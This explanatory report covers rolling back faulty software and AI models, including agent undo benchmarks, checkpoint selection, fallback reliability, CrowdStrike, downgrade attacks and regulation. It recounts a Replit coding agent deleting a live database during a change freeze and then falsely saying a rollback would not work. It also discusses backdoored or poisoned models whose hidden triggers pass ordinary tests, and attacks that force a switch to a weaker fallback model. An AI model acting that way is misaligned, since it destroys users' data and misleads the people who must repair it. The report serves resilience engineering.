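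An agent also has to know what it has done before it can undo it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a command but the confirmation gets lost, running each task once with this fault and once without. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the tasks without the fault. With it, agents that tried again succeeded in 21% of the cases they could otherwise handle, and 58% of all their trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge.

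Labelling each request so that a service can recognize a repeat raised the success rate only to 33%, because few of the services in the test checked the labels. When Sah and colleagues made every service check them, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The models had not changed, so companies that run such services can probably do more about this problem than AI developers can. But in four tasks where the fault interrupted a change halfway, neither retrying nor labelling made any run succeed.

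Agents that work by mouse and keyboard rarely go back to an earlier state unless told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed such agents off course and checked whether they restored the earlier state. To catch changes that a screenshot would not show, they replayed the rest of a successful run from the restored state to see if it still worked. EvoCUA-32B, one of the strongest open models, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Instructions to go back raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the models, but even the best models often failed. When Bang and colleagues added recovery steps to whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.8% of them, up from 70.3%, a gain that could easily be chance.

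### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on how.

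The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on months of work he could still recover. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on repairing it, so operators need a list of backups and a restore procedure that do not depend on the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the development and live databases would be separated. Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. Limiting damage this way protects users better than undo because it works even if nobody notices the mistake. However, if the agent deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes it from the live database too.

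A button marked "rollback" may also restore less than users expect. By default, Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged, and users have to restore the live database separately. Someone who restores only the code may end up, like Knight, with an old program that receives new data. However, restoring the database to its state at noon deletes every order that customers have placed since then. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind function in Claude Code is similarly limited and reverses the assistant's direct edits to files but not changes made through shell commands.

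### What a restored agent should remember

After a failed task, an operator has to decide how much of the attempt the agent should remember. If it forgets everything, it may make the same mistake again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the cause of failure in 95 runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the cause was a plan or policy that the restored agents would have repeated. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, so restoring an agent's state would probably be enough even less often for agents that spend money or change files.

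Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that needed to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wiping the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that an agent that remembers everything after a rollback will have some outdated beliefs. For example, it may remember creating a file that the rollback removed. The paper proposes discarding facts about the abandoned attempt and keeping general lessons from it. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and environment together, and adds a record of what went wrong. This is sensible, but the lessons also need checking, because an agent misled by a malicious document may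 have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Long-term memory is harder to clean, because later sessions and other agents may have acted on a false note or copied it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and that ways to undo effects outside the agent were rarer still. It argues that software has to record which memories led to each action when the action happens, since nobody can reliably work this out later.

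### How a bad version contaminates the next one

A system that learns from its own use can pass a fault on to later versions. Suppose a chatbot retrains every week on its last four weeks of conversations, and each new version gives flawed answers at the same rate as they appear in that data. A faulty version runs for one week, and 20% of its answers are flawed. The operator then restores the old weights, which give no flawed answers, for a week before resuming weekly training.

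The next version learns from four weeks of data, one of which is 20% flawed, so 5% of its own answers are flawed. Those answers then become training data too. The share of flawed answers reaches 7.8% two weeks later and eventually settles at 6%, long after the original bad week has dropped out of the data. The share would shrink toward zero if each version reproduced only half of the flaws in its data, and it would grow if training amplified them.

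After a rollback, the operator can keep the faulty version's conversations out of later training by deleting them, provided that each record shows which version produced it. User ratings of that version's answers need to be deleted too. If OpenAI had kept the thumbs-up ratings that people gave to GPT-4o's flattering answers in April 2025, a later model trained on them could have learned to flatter.

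An earlier checkpoint may already contain the flaw. An attacker may have planted poisoned examples in the training data months before anyone saw their effect. A model can also learn a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase or date, and every checkpoint that has it will pass ordinary tests. If the training has rewarded flattery from the start, no checkpoint is free of it. Going back may make the flaw milder, but the developer has to change the training to remove it.

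### Choosing a checkpoint

When nobody knows exactly when the contamination began, the operator has to weigh the risk of restoring a flawed checkpoint against the cost of going too far back. For a checkpoint that is k weeks old,

expected loss = L(k) + C × q(k)

L(k) is the value of the improvements made since the checkpoint, q(k) is the probability that the checkpoint is already contaminated, and C is the loss from restoring a contaminated checkpoint. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each week of lost improvements counts as one unit.

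| Age of checkpoint | Chance that it is contaminated | Expected loss if C is 20 | Expected loss if C is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 60% | 13 | 61 |
| 2 weeks | 35% | 9 | 37 |
| 4 weeks | 15% | 7 | 19 |
| 8 weeks | 5% | 9 | 13 |
| 16 weeks | 1% | 16.2 | 17 |

The best checkpoint is four weeks old for the less harmful flaw and eight weeks old for the more harmful one. The sixteen-week-old checkpoint is the most likely to be free of the flaw, but it goes back too far in both cases.

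A good test can replace much of this guesswork. If it reliably detects the flaw and later training never removes it, the operator can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the candidates, and repeat. Six tests are enough to find the first contaminated checkpoint among 64. A test that catches only 60% of contaminated checkpoints helps much less. If the four-week-old checkpoint passes, its chance of being contaminated falls from 15% to about 7%. Repeating the test won't help if it always misses the same hidden trigger.

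Going further back also removes more of the model's recent abilities and repairs, including security fixes, and makes it more likely that the model won't work with current tools. Developers can recover some of what is lost by retraining from the clean checkpoint on data with the contaminated part removed. Retraining takes time and computing power, and it produces a new model without the old one's track record in service.

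### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached people can become to one version when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes listing GPT-4o among several older models that OpenAI would remove from ChatGPT at the launch. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a later post in which Altman called it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, but a rollback can also take away a version that people rely on.

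*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, found that 11.3% of posts in the week after the launch complained about GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts on X. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion. About 13% came from people who depended on it for work, some of whom had built their prompts and routines around its quirks. One called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so they show what upset the protesters but not how many users agreed.

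Most users did move on from GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure probably understates demand, since OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. But the company had also used the extra months to make its newer models warmer and easier to customize.

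Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest in terms of users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the movement, lists notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether a replacement is ready among users' concerns. Users can reasonably ask for notice when a company retires a model that works. But an operator who discovers a dangerous fault cannot give two weeks' notice, and some users may prefer the faulty version, as they seemed to in OpenAI's test of the flattering update. OpenAI withdrew that update within days, before many people could build their work or a friendship around it. A rollback after six months would have been much harder on users.

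## Will the fallback work when it is needed?

A rollback that every user would accept is still useless if the old version no longer starts. When the main system breaks, people notice within minutes because they are using it. A fallback can break without anyone knowing until an emergency months later. SOHO's operators found during an emergency that its emergency mode needed a gyroscope they had switched off. Fallbacks often break because something around them changes: a password expires, a database gets a new format, or the only engineer who knew the procedure leaves.

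### How often to test

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for hidden faults. Suppose a fallback breaks at random, at a rate of λ faults per day, and the operator tests it every T days and repairs any fault at once. The chance that it breaks between two tests is about λT. The fault may come early or late in that interval, so it stays hidden for T/2 days on average. The share of the time for which the fallback is broken, called its average unavailability, is therefore about

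λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

With one fault per 1,000 days, testing every 100 days leaves the fallback broken 5% of the time, and weekly testing leaves it broken 0.35% of the time. The formula works only while λT is small. If nobody ever tests the fallback, the chance that it is broken keeps rising and reaches about two in three after three years. An AI product that changes every few weeks may break its fallback far more often than once per 1,000 days. At one fault per 100 days, even weekly testing leaves the fallback broken about 3.5% of the time.

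Operators can also test too often if each test takes the fallback out of service. If a test takes an hour and a fault occurs once every 1,000 days, the best interval between tests is about nine days. The fallback is then unavailable 0.9% of the time, half of it because of hidden faults and half because of the tests.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, which is rarely true. Suppose a quick weekly test finds 80% of faults, and only a full rehearsal every two years finds the rest. The fallback is then broken over 7% of the time, which is worse than with one complete test every 100 days. A weekly check that the old version's files still exist is a partial test of this kind.

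### When the backup fails for the same reason

A second fallback helps less if the same faults can break both. If each of two fallbacks is broken 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are broken 0.01% of the time. But if one fault in ten breaks both, perhaps because they share a login system, both are broken about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often.

The problem is even worse if one cause can disable both the main system and its fallback. The fallback is then broken on the days when the main system fails, even if its average unavailability is low.

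On November 13, 2026, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude air traffic in the US, at times on both the primary and the backup lines. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports the explanation that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave to Congress. Technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried and failed to install a new router on October 21. On November 13 the router again had trouble joining the network because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, but a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread across the network. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

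A second line protects against a cut cable, but not against a flood of messages that can reach both lines. The FAA's final fallback was to halt thousands of flights, which worked because aircraft at the gate don't need radar. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001.

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, makes a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

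CrowdStrike detected and reversed its faulty update in 78 minutes, and few AI companies have reversed a bad update that quickly. But the update file had already affected 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count in GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, and computers that kept crashing could not receive the fix. Somebody had to start each of them in Windows' safe mode and delete the file by hand. If each device took 15 minutes, the repairs would take over two million hours.

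Some organizations with encrypted disks could not do this at first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage had made some recovery keys hard to get. On July 20 CrowdStrike published an experimental way to start such machines without the key. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repairs to July 22. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again by July 29, ten days after the company withdrew the file.

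The underlying fault had been in Falcon since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule could use 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and the first four releases, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read a value for it. The July file was the first to require that value, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike had designed the file-reading component to handle faulty files, so a small fallback inside the program also failed.

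CrowdStrike let customers run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, but that choice didn't cover the rule files, which could crash any version released from February onwards. A company that pins an AI model has the same gap if the developer can still change the safety filters or serving code around the model.

CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages and rolls them back if a stage reveals a problem. This process would not have repaired crashed machines, but fewer would have crashed. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

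### The way back must not depend on what failed

The CrowdStrike repair had a circular dependency. A computer had to be running to receive the corrected file, but it could not keep running until someone removed the faulty one. Organizations may have faced a second circular dependency if they kept their encryption keys on a system that had also crashed.

A fallback must not depend on what failed. Engineers can look for such loops before an emergency by listing everything the fallback needs, such as a network connection, a password server and a person with the right access. They then cross out whatever the fault could disable. If what remains is not enough to restore the old version, the fallback doesn't cover that fault.

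A 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, published in final form in 2018, applies this rule to firmware, the low-level software that starts a device. It describes computers that keep a backup copy in separate storage, such as a second memory chip, and switch to it when they detect that the first copy is corrupt. Software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with the components that carry out the recovery. The draft also recommends that a device be able to recover both locally and over a network. Local recovery is usually quicker and works offline, but many devices have too little storage for it.

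Windows 11 now has a feature that could break the CrowdStrike loop. According to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, a computer that repeatedly fails to start enters a separate recovery environment, connects to the internet and looks for a repair. This requires a network connection, and Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, adds that the feature works only if Microsoft has published a fix and that it doesn't return the computer to an earlier version.

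An AI company can build the same kind of loop by accident if its engineers get used to asking an AI agent to install and remove software. If the agent's own model is at fault, the engineers need a way to restore the old model by hand and monitoring that doesn't use the faulty model to judge whether the rollback worked.

### Why many devices refuse to go back

Attackers also install old versions because they contain flaws that later versions fixed. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker with temporary control of a phone who installs an older version of Android, restarts the phone, and uses a flaw in that version to gain permanent control. MITRE's *TID-216* describes a group, BlackTech, that downgraded firmware in this way and then moved from companies' small foreign subsidiaries to their headquarters.

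Many devices block downgrades to versions with known security flaws, and the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires this protection on Android devices. Each part of the system has a rollback index, a number that developers raise as they fix security flaws. The device records the latest numbers in storage that reveals tampering, and rejects any version with a lower one.

This can make a fallback unusable. Some phones keep two copies of the system so that they can return to the old one if an update fails. In an example from the Android Open Source Project, the two parts of the older copy are numbered 42 and 101, and those of the newer copy are numbered 43 and 103. The phone can start either copy while its record of the lowest numbers it accepts is 42 and 101. Once that record changes to 43 and 103, the phone rejects the older copy, even if the newer one is faulty. Copperhead's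 *Verified boot* notes that manufacturers have been reluctant to raise the numbers in the earliest stage of startup, possibly because they want to keep testing old releases.

The main design decision is when to raise the number. MITRE's *MID-030* compares two options:

- The device can raise it automatically, as soon as the new version has passed its authenticity checks and started. This leaves attackers no time to go back, but it leaves the owner none either. The manufacturer can still repackage the old version under a higher number.
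- The device can wait for a message from a management service confirming that the new version has no known faults. Until the message arrives, the owner can go back, but so can an attacker. An attacker who blocks the message may also keep the device from ever accepting the new version.

Waiting for confirmation is the better choice for a device whose AI model changes often. Authenticity checks verify who made an update, but not whether the model behaves well, and a fault in its behaviour may take weeks to appear. However, attackers could still exploit known security flaws during those weeks.

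NIST's draft offers a compromise in which only someone physically at the machine can approve a downgrade. This stops remote attackers from approving one, but it is slow if millions of devices need to be rolled back at once. NIST also warns that automatic recovery may reinstall the version the attacker broke into, so the attack and the recovery repeat.

AI services have their own kind of downgrade attack. If a suspicious request switches the conversation to an older model, an attacker can trigger the switch on purpose and then attack the older model, which is easier to deceive. In the test of Fable 5.1 with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the fallback model.

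### Faster patches and the outages of November 2026

AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that a safe version of software stops being safe sooner. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A customer who undid all of that month's updates would lose up to that many fixes. Most of them may not matter much, since the security firm VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. But someone has to work out which flaws are dangerous in the old version before anyone can call it safe.

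Hurried patches can also break the systems they are meant to protect. Several large US systems failed within about a week in November 2026, and many officials and security experts blamed the rush to patch. Some of the explanations are better supported than others.

| What failed | When | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | November 12–13 | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | Microsoft's final report |
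| Air traffic control | November 13 | A forced router installation on a flawed line | The head of the FAA |
| An internal NSA communications system | Week of November 16 | Botched security patches | Senator Mark Warner's office |
| Online services at several large banks | Week of November 16 | Botched security patches | Senator Mark Warner's office |

The evidence on the NSA and the banks is second-hand. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes the senator's spokesperson and cites a Washington Sun report that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, also covers the claim. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. The claim and Clayton's statement could both be true, since separate organizations can make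 the same kind of mistake in the same week.

The two outages with the most detailed explanations don't fit the theory well. The FAA was upgrading old equipment. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect at Microsoft came from a July update, so it had been in place for about four months. Microsoft (2026) explains that three ordinary conditions exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

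Rolling back to the previous week's version would probably not have helped Microsoft, because that version would also have had the July defect. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic. That is the right response to one broken server, but if heavy load is breaking the servers, the extra traffic can bring down the next ones.

Experts disagree about whether companies should slow down. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. That is a good argument for patching quickly, but not for patching every machine at once, since even an urgent patch can go to a few machines for an hour first.

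If a security patch breaks something, rolling it back reopens the security hole. The operator can reduce the risk by also turning off the vulnerable function or disconnecting the system from the internet until a better patch is ready. Adding urgent security fixes to the fallback version as they come out is safer. But each fix changes the fallback, so the operator has to test it again, and its past performance in service becomes slightly weaker evidence that it is reliable.

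### Keeping an old model ready

To bring back an old model, a developer needs its saved weights, the rest of its configuration, and enough computing power to run it. A customer whose software uses an old model as its backup has less control, because the developer may retire that model. Customers should therefore check the shutdown dates of their backup models as carefully as those of their main model.

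In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a retired model for research or because a newer one has a serious fault. But it did not promise to keep the models running, and explained that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI could return GPT-4o to subscribers soon after withdrawing it in August 2025 because it still had the model and the means to run it, but restoring it a year later might have taken much longer.

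Computing capacity is the easiest part of a fallback to overlook. Suppose a new model keeps 1,000 servers fully busy, and the old model needs 50% more computing per answer. After a rollback, the same servers can handle only two-thirds of the requests. If the operator has no plan for the other third, the overload may crash the old model too. The operator should decide in advance which users will have to wait, or which requests a smaller model can handle.

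Two models from one company are also likely to fail for the same reasons. During Anthropic's outage of June 16, 2026, for example, a customer who used an Opus model as the backup for a Sonnet model could have had trouble with both. A government can also withdraw several models at once, as the US did with its directive that same month. A backup from another company avoids most of these problems, but it needs more testing because prompts and tools that work well with one model may not work well with another.

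### Ways to test a fallback

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose to see what happens. For an AI agent, they might make the main model stop responding, send malformed commands or put a false note into the agent's memory. CrowdStrike included fault injection and rollback tests in its list of improvements after July 2024. The fault has to be severe enough to reveal weaknesses in the fallback. Turning off one server, for example, will not reveal that the rollback tool, the password system and the main model all run on the same cluster.

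Rehearsing a rollback also tests the people who carry it out. Hilton's advice to roll back on purpose every few weeks is a good start, but an experienced engineer with every tool working will make the procedure look easier than it is. Teams could sometimes give the job to whoever is on call that night and forbid the use of the main system. They should also measure how long the rollback takes, since the fallback has to be in place before serious harm occurs.

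Rehearsals alone can't show that a fallback is highly reliable. After ten successes in a row, an operator can be 95% confident only that the fallback fails less than about 26% of the time. Bringing that figure down to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. These figures apply to real emergencies only if the rehearsals resemble them.

Live traffic provides evidence much faster. If a service handles a million requests a day and permanently sends 1% of them to the old version, the old version answers a request about every nine seconds. Software can therefore raise an alarm within a minute if the old version stops working. For faults of this kind, T in the unavailability formula falls from weeks to almost zero.

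With this method, some users always get the old version, which shouldn't serve anyone if it has a dangerous security flaw. The method also doesn't show whether the old version could handle the other 99% of requests. To find out, the operator could occasionally move a whole region to the old version for an hour at a busy time, with the new version ready to take over again.

### What the rules require

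Hardly any general AI rule requires a developer to be able to restore an earlier version. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The people overseeing a system must be able to stop it in a safe state |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | The system must withstand errors and faults, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option |
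| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Same dates | A provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard for aircraft | A monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe recovery function |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organizations have a way to override or deactivate a failing system, and people responsible for doing so |
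| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reports |

The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay its rules for high-risk AI. The start date moves from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

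Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a fallback, but it relies on the system having a safe state to stop in, which many AI agents lack. Under Article 20, a provider could roll back a faulty system, but could also repair it or take it off the market. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later behaviour. This addresses one way a bad version can affect the next, but it doesn't require developers to keep a clean version to return to.

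ASTM F3269 is the most specific because it describes an arrangement much like Simplex. It suits machines with measurable limits but is little help with a chatbot.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep an old model, reserve capacity for it or rehearse a rollback. A developer could promise to do these things in the safety framework it must publish, much as a medical device maker could in an FDA change plan. The most useful promise would be to publish the date of the last full rehearsal, how long it took and whether it worked.
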